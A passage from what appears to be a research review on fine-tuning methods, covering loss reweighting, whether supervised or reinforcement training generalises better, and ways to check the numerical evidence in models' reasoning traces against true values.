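The factor $1/p$ is 100 for a token with a probability of 1% and about 1.1 for one with 90%, so unlikely tokens dominate training. Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by $p$, which cancels the factor. They report better results than with standard fine-tuning on mathematics, code and tasks with images.

This change might work less well for computed features. Until the model has learned to measure a value, such as an interval of 214 milliseconds, it assigns that value a low probability, and the new weighting would make the model learn less from such unlikely tokens. Testing the method on traces with measurements would show whether this happens.

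Two later papers suggest that the generalisation depends on further conditions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) finds that, for models that take images and text, supervised training generalises better when it concentrates on easy and medium-difficulty examples. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the length of training, the quality of the data and the ability of the original model. It points out that Chu and colleagues trained only briefly, and that many comparisons test whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones.

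Given these replies, the claim that supervised training memorises is too broad. Supervised training can transfer to new instructions and harder puzzles if the data are varied and include reasoning. Reinforcement learning still had a modest advantage on new combinations in TimeThink's matched comparison. All of this evidence concerns whether answers are correct, and a model that has learned to answer correctly under a new rule may still describe its input falsely.

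### Evidence on new tasks

None of these studies measures evidence accuracy on tasks absent from training. Boileau and colleagues compared statements with computed features, but only for new series from a generator used in training. The closest result comes from work on text. Training with FaithRL on questions about documents also raised the share of supported steps on school mathematics, but a language model judged whether the steps were supported.

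TimeThink's generator would make it easy to run a better test on new combinations. The generator has every fact behind each held-out question, so a program could extract the numbers from a model's trace and compare them with the true values. As with BrainCoT, the baseline would be a model that writes typical values.

On a new task with real data, a program could still check part of a trace. Suppose a model attributes a machine's failure to a worn bearing because the temperature rose by 12 degrees in the last hour. The program can check the temperature rise against the sensor readings, even if only an engineer can judge whether a worn bearing caused the failure.
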